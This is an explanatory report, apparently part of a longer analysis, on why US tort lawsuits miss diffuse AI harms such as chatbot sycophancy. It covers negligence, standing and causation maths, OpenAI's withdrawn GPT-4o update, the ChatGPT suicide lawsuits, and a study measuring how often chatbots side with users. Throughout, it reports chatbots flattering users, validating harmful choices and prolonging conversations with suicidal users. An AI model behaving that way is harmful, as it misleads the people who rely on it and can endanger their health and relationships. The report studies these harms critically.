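# AI harms that lawsuits miss: sycophancy, covert persuasion, undetected deception and weakened thinking, and what oversight could cover them

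## What a lawsuit needs before it can act on a harm

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone in the United States, the main legal remedy is a lawsuit in tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. The injured person finds a lawyer and persuades a court that somebody else should pay, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. Some AI harms do not fit this process well. The harm may be too slight to sue over, the person harmed may not notice it, or the harm may be to society as a whole when millions of people consult the same few systems. Diffuse harm is harm spread so thinly over many people that no single loss is worth a lawsuit, though the total may be large.

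One source of such harm is misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its users or developers intend or would endorse, such as approval in place of accuracy. Developers commonly use preference training, in which people or automated systems rate a chatbot's answers and the model learns to give answers that earn high ratings. Raters tend to like agreement, so a frequent by-product is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else.

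Martin and Ruth are imaginary users of the same sycophantic chatbot. Martin tells it he suspects he no longer needs his heart medicine, and it warmly replies that he knows his own body best. He stops taking the pills, collapses a week later and spends nine days in hospital. The conversation is still on his phone. Ruth describes a quarrel with her sister, and the chatbot replies just as warmly that her anger is justified, so she doesn't ring her sister that month. After a year of such conversations, she is slightly more self-righteous and slightly slower to apologise, but she would recommend the chatbot to anyone who asked. The same training produced both replies. Martin can probably find a lawyer, but Ruth doesn't realise that the chatbot may have harmed her, so she has no reason to look for one.

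### Negligence and product liability

Negligence is the broadest claim open to a plaintiff harmed by AI. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it by taking less than reasonable care, and that the breach caused an injury for which a court can award damages.

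Martin can easily establish duty. A company whose activity poses a foreseeable risk of physical injury owes reasonable care to the people it endangers, and a company that lets the public ask a chatbot about medicines can foresee that some people will act on the answers. Breach is harder to prove, because Martin needs to know whether the company tested the chatbot on medical questions, what the tests found, and whether the company failed to make a cheap correction that was available. He can learn this in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and data. Where a chatbot has behaved egregiously, Ramakrishnan expects that the injured plaintiff will probably find enough evidence in discovery to reach a jury. But Ramakrishnan worries that the expense lowers the settlement a plaintiff can get and may keep some from suing at all. He would let juries infer carelessness from a clear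 malfunction without further evidence.

Martin does not have to explain what went on inside the model. Abraham and Sharkey argue this in *Untangling AI Liability*, disagreeing with scholars who think that AI's opacity defeats tort law. Negligence depends on whether the company behaved reasonably by an objective standard, and a court can decide that without reconstructing the machine's "decision".

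Causation has two parts. The first is but-for causation, which means that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The company's lawyers will point out that Martin already wanted to stop his pills in the first line of the log, and he will respond that he was still taking them until he read the reply. The second is proximate cause, which limits liability to foreseeable kinds of harm. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, explains that this is difficult to apply to misalignment because developers know that models can come to pursue the wrong goal, but can rarely foresee the particular way in which one will. Foreseeability then depends on how generally the court describes the risk. Lior argues for a general description, since developers could otherwise answer every claim by saying that misalignment is unpredictable, and she thinks existing doctrine leaves judges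 and juries free to adopt one. The problem is milder with sycophancy, because developers have known for years that their models flatter people and can foresee that some of those people will ask about medicine.

Damages give Martin no trouble. He has a hospital bill, lost wages and nine bad days.

Ruth could perhaps show that the company was careless if it knew how much its chatbot flattered people and released it anyway. But the general duty of care concerns physical injury, and she has none. She would also struggle to show that she would have called her sister if she hadn't used the chatbot, because people stay angry with their sisters without one. And it is hard to say what sum would put her back where she was.

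Product liability is another route, and it focuses less on the company's conduct than on what it sold. A plaintiff typically argues that the design was defective or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. Courts mainly judge a design either by asking whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or by weighing its risks against its benefits, usually by comparison with a feasible alternative. In Martin's case, the alternative might be a version of the chatbot trained to push back when a user proposes to stop a prescribed drug. These claims require a product, and according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and even a ruling that it is a product would leave out harm that occurs without any commercial sale or distribution, such as when a company runs a model internally. Product liability does little for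 Ruth, because an ordinary consumer may well expect a friendly chatbot to take her side, and even a defective design wouldn't give Ruth a claim without an injury.

Both kinds of suit give limited protection against pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or property, and against emotional harm without physical injury. The usual reasons are practical. One careless act can set off a chain of small financial losses across a whole economy, and making the defendant pay for all of them would be out of proportion to the fault. Buyers and sellers can also settle many such risks by contract. Emotional distress is common, hard to verify and easy to exaggerate. Courts make exceptions, for instance for clients who lose money by relying on a professional adviser, or for people distressed by narrowly escaping an accident.

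Ramakrishnan gives two cases that fall outside the exceptions. In one, a developer's carelessness lets an AI sales agent defraud a customer. In the other, a chatbot foreseeably draws an underage user into sexualised conversation and causes severe distress. He argues that nobody is liable in either case under settled negligence doctrine. He proposes extending the duty of care to economic and emotional injury where the model does something that would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. That would close a real gap, but it would not cover Ruth, because a friend's flattery is neither an intentional tort nor a crime. He also suggests a duty based on the safety consumers can legitimately expect, which might reach somewhat further if courts came to regard candour as part of safety.

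### Who may bring the case

A plaintiff in a federal court also needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The leading recent decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses an extra check that compared only a customer's first and last name with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Law-abiding people who shared a name with someone on the list therefore came up as a "potential match". In 2011, a salesman at a Nissan dealership refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because of such an alert. Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people with the same alert in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

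The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that most of the class had no standing. During the seven months at issue, TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 people, including Ramirez, to other businesses. The Court considered this harm close to defamation, so those people could sue over the company's careless procedures. The other 6,332 could not, because their files had stayed inside the company. The majority compared those files to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer. Only Ramirez could bring the two claims about the format of letters TransUnion had sent to the class, because nobody had shown that any other member had opened them.

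The majority asks whether an injury has a "close relationship" to a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. Bodily injury and lost money easily meet this test, and damage to reputation or the disclosure of private information can too. Congress may let people sue over a real harm that the law had neglected, but in the majority's view it may not turn a harmless violation of a statute into an injury. In the opinion's example, a factory in Maine pollutes a neighbour's land. The neighbour may sue, but a resident of Hawaii who merely objects to the pollution may not, even if a statute purports to allow both suits.

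Two parts of the ruling matter for Ruth. People who face an imminent and substantial risk can ask a court to order a company to stop, but a risk that has not yet come about does not by itself support a claim for damages. It also counted against the 6,332, in the majority's view, that there was no evidence they knew of the alerts, so many would first learn of their "injury" when a cheque arrived. Harms that depend on going unnoticed will often face the same objection. Unnoticed harm can still be concrete, though. Ramirez presented no evidence at trial about what the other class members had gone through, yet the Court accepted that all 1,853 were injured once their reports had been sent out. Their injury resembled an old tort, but it is not obvious which old tort resembles becoming more self-righteous.

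The dissenters thought the majority had overruled Congress. Justice Elena Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. Justice Clarence Thomas noted that state courts apply their own rules on standing, even to claims under federal law. An AI case that a federal court must turn away may therefore go ahead in a state court.

The federal rule has already blocked claims in lawsuits over AI. Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, describes a suit against the software company GitHub. A federal court dismissed the privacy claims in 2023 because the plaintiffs had not identified the sensitive information that the company had allegedly misused. Solow-Niederman argues that such rulings amount to regulation because they determine which AI harms the law recognizes, and that litigation may leave some harms without a remedy,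 including those that affect people collectively.

### Proving causation from rates

Martin can show the court a particular reply and what he did next. Many plaintiffs could not. Suppose that someone develops depression after months of heavy chatbot use, and that no single exchange in the logs explains it. The plaintiff then has to argue from groups. Let p1 be the rate of depression among people who use the chatbot, and p0 the rate among comparable people who do not. The probability of causation is the chance that an exposed person's outcome was due to the exposure:

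(p1 − p0) / p1

In a hypothetical example, 15 of every 10,000 users become depressed in a year, compared with 10 of every 10,000 similar non-users. Ten of the 15 would therefore have become depressed anyway, and five are extra cases. Because nothing identifies those five, each of the 15 has a probability of causation of 5/15, or one in three.

In a civil case the plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above one half. If p1 is the rate of harm among people exposed to the conduct and p0 is the rate among people who weren't, that probability is (p1 − p0) / p1. It is above one half only when p1 > 2p0, so the exposure must more than double the rate. If the rate exactly doubles, from 10 to 20, the probability is only one half and the plaintiff loses.

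At the rates above, 150,000 of 100 million users become depressed in a year. The chatbot accounts for 50,000 of these cases, but none of the 150,000 people can win on the rates alone. If the rate among users were 25 in 10,000, the probability of causation would be 60 per cent, and all 250,000 sufferers could use the rates to show causation, including the 100,000 who would have become depressed without the chatbot. So the rule can make a company pay too little or too much. It will usually be too little when an AI system makes a common problem somewhat more common.

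The formula assumes that the exposure never prevents the outcome. If an exposure both causes and prevents it, the formula gives only a minimum for the probability of causation. This may well be true of chatbots, since a conversation that worsens one person's mood can lift another's. Suppose that among the 10,000 users, the chatbot prevents depression in four of the ten people who would otherwise have developed it. Then only six of the 15 cases would have happened anyway, and the chatbot caused the other nine. The true probability of causation is 9/15, or 60 per cent, which is enough to win, but the formula still gives one in three.

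It also assumes that the groups are comparable. If lonely people use chatbots more, loneliness accounts for some of the difference between the rates. The cleanest remedy is to randomly assign people to the chatbot or to different versions of it. Plaintiffs also rarely rely on rates alone. A plaintiff with no history of depression and a log full of bleak conversations may persuade a court that the chatbot is more likely to have caused her harm than the average rates suggest, and courts differ over how strictly to require a doubled rate when there is other evidence.

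A plaintiff who has used several chatbots may also be unable to tell which company's chatbot caused the harm. Lior proposes market share liability, under which each manufacturer of a near-identical product pays in proportion to its share of sales. Courts devised it for the drug DES, whose injuries appeared long after patients had taken it, and have been reluctant to apply it elsewhere. Even if courts extended it to chatbots, it would settle only which companies pay, and the plaintiff would still have to prove that chatbots caused the harm.

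### When the threat of a lawsuit deters

Tort law aims to deter harm as well as compensate for it, and a company might take good care even if only a few victims ever sued. The standard account of when companies will do so is the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). It compares liability with regulation on four counts: whether companies or public authorities know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for all the harm they might do, how likely they are to escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Companies usually know their own activities best, which favours liability. Liability is also often cheaper to run, because courts have work to do only when somebody sues. Regulation looks better if companies cannot pay or if nobody is likely to sue them. Shavell therefore concludes that liability should mainly govern the typical accidents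 of tort law, and that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the argument into algebra. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if the accident happens. The best outcome for society is the level of care that minimises

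x + p(x)h

A company that faces only the threat of lawsuits minimises something else:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that a suit follows the harm, and y is what the company owns. If a suit is certain and the company can pay in full, the two expressions are the same and the company takes the right amount of care. If q is below one, or if h exceeds y, it takes too little care. Shavell says q might be low because the harm is hard to trace to its source or is highly dispersed.

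In this model, the regulator does not know h for each company, so it sets a single standard based on the average risk. That standard is too strict for safer companies and too lax for more dangerous ones. Regulation still works better than liability when q or y is low enough, or when companies pose similar risks. In intermediate cases, the best policy combines a minimum standard for every company with the threat of lawsuits, which pushes riskier companies to exceed the standard. But if q is low enough, liability adds nothing, because no company does more than the standard requires.

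Now suppose that 100 million people use a shopping assistant. Agreeable answers earned high ratings in training, so the assistant tells each user that the slightly more expensive item they already liked is the sensible choice. Each loses $2, for a total harm of $200 million. That many users is plausible, since the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. A $2 loss is concrete, so standing is not the difficulty this time. The limits on pure economic loss might defeat a negligence claim, but a user is unlikely to bring one, because filing it would cost her many times what she could recover. Unless a class action can pool the claims, q is close to zero.

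Suppose also that the company could have prevented the whole loss by spending $20 million on better training and tests. Society would have gained a net $180 million. Considering liability alone, the company would save money only if q × $200 million exceeded $20 million, which requires q to be above one in ten. If the same $200 million loss had fallen on 100 people who lost $2 million each, most of them would have hired lawyers, and the company would have had a strong reason to spend the money. In the original case, it might still spend the money to protect its reputation or because its engineers dislike releasing a sycophantic model, but the threat of lawsuits would have little to do with it.

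This is a good argument for looking beyond liability, though it does not show that regulators would do well. Liability has an advantage in the model because each company knows the harm it might do. In an extension, Shavell supposes instead that the regulator knows something about the risk that the companies do not, and regulation can then correct for companies that underestimate it. With sycophancy, quite possibly neither the regulator nor the companies know the risk. Accident statistics don't include the loss of $2 per person, so somebody has to measure it before a regulator can set a sensible standard or a company can sensibly meet one.

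Four questions determine how far a lawsuit can address a particular harm. The first is who would sue. That person must know about the harm, have standing and be able to recover more than the case would cost. The second is what would prove causation. This could be a log that shows the turning point or a comparison of rates, in which case the question is whether the exposure doubles them. The third is what the loss is and whether courts compensate that kind of loss. The fourth is who holds the evidence. Martin has his own log, but the figures for p1 and p0, and the results of any trial in which the company gave different users different versions, are on the company's servers, if the company collected them. The company has a reason not to collect them, because it might have to hand them over. A plaintiff usually gets access to them only in discovery, after a judge has let the case proceed, so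 Ruth would have to sue before she could see the data that might show she had grounds to sue.

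## The private lawsuits over ChatGPT, delusion and suicide

In May 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published what it had found on its own servers without a court order, after an update made the chatbot so eager to please that the company withdrew it within days. That August, a family sued OpenAI over their son's death, and by December 2026 one California judge had 33 such suits before him. These suits show fairly clearly which harms from a sycophantic chatbot a court can deal with.

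### How an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic

ChatGPT then ran on a model called GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024 and revised several times. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that these revisions train the model to favour answers that score well on a set of reward signals. Some signals reward correctness or safety, and others reward answers that users like. The model's behaviour depends on the weight given to each signal.

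A small change in how training signals are weighted can be enough to make a model flatter users. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the company's main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.6. If it counts for 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.4. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody decided that it should flatter.

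OpenAI diagnosed this kind of problem in its April update, which added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and outsiders don't have the training data to check it.

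The tests before launch missed the problem because none of them measured it. OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, and its safety tests mostly concerned users who mean harm. It then tried the update on a small number of ordinary users, who liked it. Their approval was weak evidence because the trial relied on much the same signal as the training. Only some of the experts who chat with each new model before launch noticed anything, reporting that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

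The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Besides flattering people, the update had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", in the company's words. Ruth could have had her conversation about her sister that weekend. If she did, she has no claim, and OpenAI's monitoring and its users' feedback protected her from a second such conversation, four months before the first family sued.

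### From one case in Florida to 33 in California

The ChatGPT suits follow the pattern of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her son died by suicide. He had been using Character.AI, the company's app, in which people talk to invented characters. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

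In 2025 the judge let much of the case go ahead. Character.AI had argued that users have a free-speech right under the First Amendment to receive what its chatbot writes. The court accepted that the company could assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output is protected speech, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). For claims that arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", the court also rejected the argument that the app is a service, as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

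It isn't clear which side of that line sycophancy falls on. Users encounter it only as words, which look like ideas and expressions, but developers produce it by choosing reward signals, which looks like design. OpenAI's account of the April update helps plaintiffs because it traces the words to training decisions. The Florida ruling does not bind California courts, and the case will not reach a jury because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it in January 2026.

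Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first such suit against OpenAI on August 26, 2025, alleging product liability, negligence and wrongful death after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died. ChatGPT had become Adam's "confidant and therapist", according to the complaint as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The Raines say OpenAI could have detected and stopped these conversations, since it already uses such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If that is right, it will help them prove breach, because the company had the precaution available and used it for another purpose.

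Seven more suits followed on November 6, four by families of people who had died by suicide and three by people who had survived delusions. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The complaints concern the model in general, so the plaintiffs don't need to have used it during the few days of the April update. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) describes the case of Rita Chesterton, who had a psychotic break in July 2025, nearly three months after OpenAI had gone back to the earlier version.

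The plaintiffs' lawyers then asked for a single judge to handle the California cases. Judge Stephen Murphy agreed on February 3, 2026, and his order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), coordinated twelve suits as proceeding no. 5431. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. Coordination avoids repeated testimony and contradictory rulings, while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. It also put every case on hold, including the Raines', until a new judge took over.

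By December 1, 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. If the court agrees with OpenAI, the strict product liability claims will fail, and the families will have to prove that the company was careless.

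Michigan Public (2026) reports seven federal suits by families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families say OpenAI flagged the shooter's account and failed to alert the authorities. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits by state attorneys general, who do not need an injured plaintiff.

### What made these suits possible

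A death or a stay in a psychiatric hospital is hard to miss, so these plaintiffs knew something had gone badly wrong. Close relatives can also sue after a death, through a wrongful death claim for their own loss or a survival claim, which is the case the dead person could have brought. Most of the early ChatGPT suits combine the two, with a parent or spouse as plaintiff.

The chat logs matter just as much, because without them relatives can seldom reconstruct in such detail what someone heard and read before dying by suicide. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, sued over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026. He says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in just three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT took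 on the role of a philosophy mentor, introduced existential ideas unprompted, and kept the conversation going after Mathias said he was thinking of suicide.

A chat log does not settle but-for causation. OpenAI can argue in many of these cases that an illness came first and the long conversations were a symptom of it. The Habibs' lawyers have anticipated this argument and stress that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents the family. A plaintiff can avoid relying on rates by ruling out the other explanations one at a time.

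Courts know how to value most of what these plaintiffs have lost. Chesterton asks for compensation for her economic losses and for pain and suffering, punitive damages, a refund of her ChatGPT subscription, and an order requiring OpenAI to add stronger protections and warnings. Of this money, Ruth could plausibly claim only the refund, if she pays for her chatbot, and a few months' subscription would hardly cover the cost of filing.

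### The people who do not sue

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the percentage of users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week, but doesn't give the number of people. Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the number of weekly users at 800 million, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. The plaintiffs' petition for coordination gives a figure of 67.7 million for the United States in August. If Americans show these signs as often as everyone else, the percentages translate into the following numbers of people.

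| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People worldwide | People in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 47,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 102,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 102,000 |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the worldwide total lies between 1.2 million and just under 3 million.

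These figures give a rough rate among ChatGPT users, but they cannot show how many cases ChatGPT caused, because OpenAI gave no rate for similar non-users. They are therefore not evidence that OpenAI has avoided a million claims beyond the 33 lawsuits. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts were common long before chatbots. Many of these people would have been ill anyway, and ChatGPT may have persuaded some of them to get help. OpenAI also warns that when a condition is this rare, even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

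Still, even if ChatGPT had seriously worsened the condition of only one in a hundred of the 47,000 Americans in the first row, that would be about 470 people in a single week, or 14 times the number of coordinated suits. The gap may narrow, since the number of suits nearly tripled between February and December 2026 and injured people often take years to find a lawyer. Others will never find one because they do not connect their illness with the chatbot or would rather not read their conversations aloud in court.

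Lawsuits are least likely to reach the people in the third row. The complaints discuss emotional dependence at length, but they present it as how ChatGPT led someone to a breakdown. All eight suits in the original petition allege delusions, suicidal thoughts or a death. None comes from a person who has simply let friendships lapse in favour of a chatbot, although OpenAI's own definition of emotional reliance covers attachment at the expense of real-world relationships. Ruth would not appear in any of the three rows.

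### Whether fixing the severe cases fixes the mild ones

One could reply that Ruth doesn't need her own lawsuit, because the same training produced both her chatbot's flattery and the advice that put Martin in hospital. If a company retrained its model for fear of lawsuits over cases like Martin's, the change would protect Ruth too.

The April update fits this reply quite well. OpenAI withdrew it for all users, whatever they had been talking about. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a release. OpenAI faced no injury suit over ChatGPT when it did this, but the suits that followed encourage the same kind of change. The plaintiffs call sycophancy itself a design defect, so a large verdict could make a flattering model more expensive to run in general.

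The changes that OpenAI announced in October 2025 fit it less well. By then ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers on psychosis and mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance, and trained the model to follow them. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the model's answers. OpenAI also sent sensitive conversations to safer models, expanded access to crisis hotlines, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

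OpenAI estimates that answers falling short of its guides became 65 to 80 per cent less common in these areas. In a separate comparison on difficult conversations, clinicians found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. These are big improvements, even considering that OpenAI designed the tests.

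But nearly all of this depends on a conversation that shows signs of distress or unhealthy attachment, and Ruth is only cross with her sister. Her messages would not bring up a hotline or switch her to a safer model. OpenAI's figures do not measure whether GPT-5 is more likely than GPT-4o to suggest that her sister may have a point. Experiments on everyday advice would need to test that. The training on emotional reliance comes closest to helping her, since it teaches the model to encourage contact with other people, and some of that may carry over to conversations like hers.

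A victory for the plaintiffs wouldn't force OpenAI to go further either. A company that has to pay damages still chooses its own precautions, and the cheapest way to avoid paying for deaths is probably to address conversations like those that preceded them. Chesterton's request for stronger protections and warnings could have much the same result. Making the model less agreeable with everyone is a more thorough remedy, but users like agreement, so the company may lose some customers.

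Even for severe cases, narrow precautions may come too late. Mathias Habib died half a year after the October changes. According to the complaint, his conversations turned dark after he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, and he first expressed suicidal thoughts in late March. If that account is accurate, a crisis detector would have had little to detect before then, but a model less likely to encourage a teenager's gloomy philosophy could have helped from the start. The reply is therefore right that a general cure for sycophancy would protect both Martin and Ruth, but its assumption that lawsuits by people like Martin will make a company choose that cure is mistaken.

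### Slow courts and defendants who cannot pay

Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, argues that courts are too slow to be the main regulator of AI. Most of his evidence comes from copyright. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and the case has since accumulated more than 1,300 docket entries without coming near a decision. He also thinks delay changes the outcome, because companies and investors come to depend on the disputed practice while a case drags on, and judges become reluctant to condemn it.

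That second effect is probably weaker in injury cases, because an award to the Raines would not threaten the whole industry the way a ruling that developers may not train models on copyrighted text would. But the injury cases are slow too. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the Raines sued 15 months later. By October 2025 ChatGPT had a different default model. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and Judge Murphy put the suits on hold. As of early December 2026, two and a half years after the release, no jury has decided any of the coordinated cases, and the first to do so will be judging a model that ChatGPT no longer offers.

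A late verdict can still compensate a family, and companies can take more care before one arrives. OpenAI announced its October changes two months after the Raines sued, but it had already been working on such problems, so the timing is weak evidence that the suit prompted them. Litigation over social media also suggests that slow courts can eventually hold companies liable. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google to a 20-year-old woman who had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. But developers revise chatbots every few months, so a verdict that slow gives little guidance about the current version. Wilf-Townsend wants lawmakers to supplement private suits with agency rules, clear safe harbours, independent auditors or faster court procedures.

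A family that wins must still collect the money. In Shavell's model, the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the value of its assets, so a start-up with few assets has less reason to take care than a rich company whose chatbot is equally dangerous. In a bankruptcy, injured people usually rank behind lenders with security over the company's assets, and a buyer at a bankruptcy auction can often take the business free of its old debts. Garcia could sue Google as well as Character.AI, but a family harmed by a start-up without a wealthy partner may have only the bankrupt company's assets to claim against. If those assets sold for $30 million, they would pay for five awards of $6 million each, the Los Angeles figure, if the lenders and bankruptcy lawyers took nothing first.

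## Everyday advice that takes the user's side

The ChatGPT lawsuits concern delusions and deaths, but many more people ask chatbots about quarrels like Ruth's. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice. The researchers measured how often chatbots take the user's side, then ran three experiments on how people feel about a quarrel afterwards.

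### How often chatbots side with the user

The researchers collected 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer from a newspaper columnist or a highly rated forum comment. They put the same requests to 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. An automated judge then sorted the answers into those that explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do, those that explicitly disapproved, those that approved only by implication, and those that took no position. The main measure is the action endorsement rate:

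approvals / (approvals + disapprovals)

It leaves out implicit and neutral answers because human annotators often disagreed about which was which.

By this measure, people sided with the advice-seeker 39 per cent of the time, and the models 77 to 94 per cent of the time. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans", is therefore a gap in percentage points. Among answers that took a clear position, the models were more than twice as likely as people to affirm the user. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* misread the figure as meaning that a model is 49 per cent more likely than a person to do so.

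However, most answers took no clear position. A preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports the raw counts, and the results look different when the neutral and implicit answers are added back.

| Who answered | Approved | Disapproved | Implicit or neutral | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
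| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% | 77% |

Mistral-7B approved of users slightly less often than people did, but its endorsement rate was still 77 per cent because it hardly ever disapproved. None of the 11 models disapproved in more than about 7 per cent of its answers. The models are more alike in how rarely they tell users they are wrong than in how often they praise them. Several of them might have given Ruth a fairly bland reply, but none was likely to tell her to ring her sister.

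GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o on the endorsement rate, so replacing the older model did not by itself help people like Ruth. The tests ended in August 2025, before OpenAI's October changes. The GPT-4o version tested dated from November 2024, months before the update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy, so withdrawing that update would not have fixed the problem either.

Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on who was at fault. The voters had blamed the poster in all 2,000. The models cleared the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average, and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives a range from 18 per cent for Gemini to 79 per cent for Qwen. One user had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the user's intention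 to clean up "commendable". This result is weaker evidence than the advice questions because the right answer is always that the poster was wrong, so every error counts as sycophancy and a model choosing at random between the two verdicts would clear 50 per cent of posters.

The last test used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models gave a clear answer, they approved of the conduct 47 per cent of the time on average. This test had no human comparison.

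### What one conversation changes

The three experiments had 2,405 participants, all in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum in which strangers had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to regard them as the opposite.

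Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The average of those three ratings was used as a score for willingness to repair the conflict. The table gives the effect of the flattering version relative to the critical one, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

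| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined dispute, adviser presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effects are clear, but they are smaller when people discuss their own lives. Willingness to repair fell by 28 per cent in the first experiment and by 10 per cent in the live chat. Neither the tone nor the supposed source significantly changed these two outcomes. People trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much.

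These are all stated intentions, which participants reported within minutes of the conversation. The closest measure of behaviour came from the imagined disputes, where participants wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read the critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read the flattering one. That is a large difference, but the researchers treat the analysis as exploratory, and the recipients were fictional. The experiments did not track what participants later did in their own lives, such as whether they contacted a relative.

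### Flattery compared with what?

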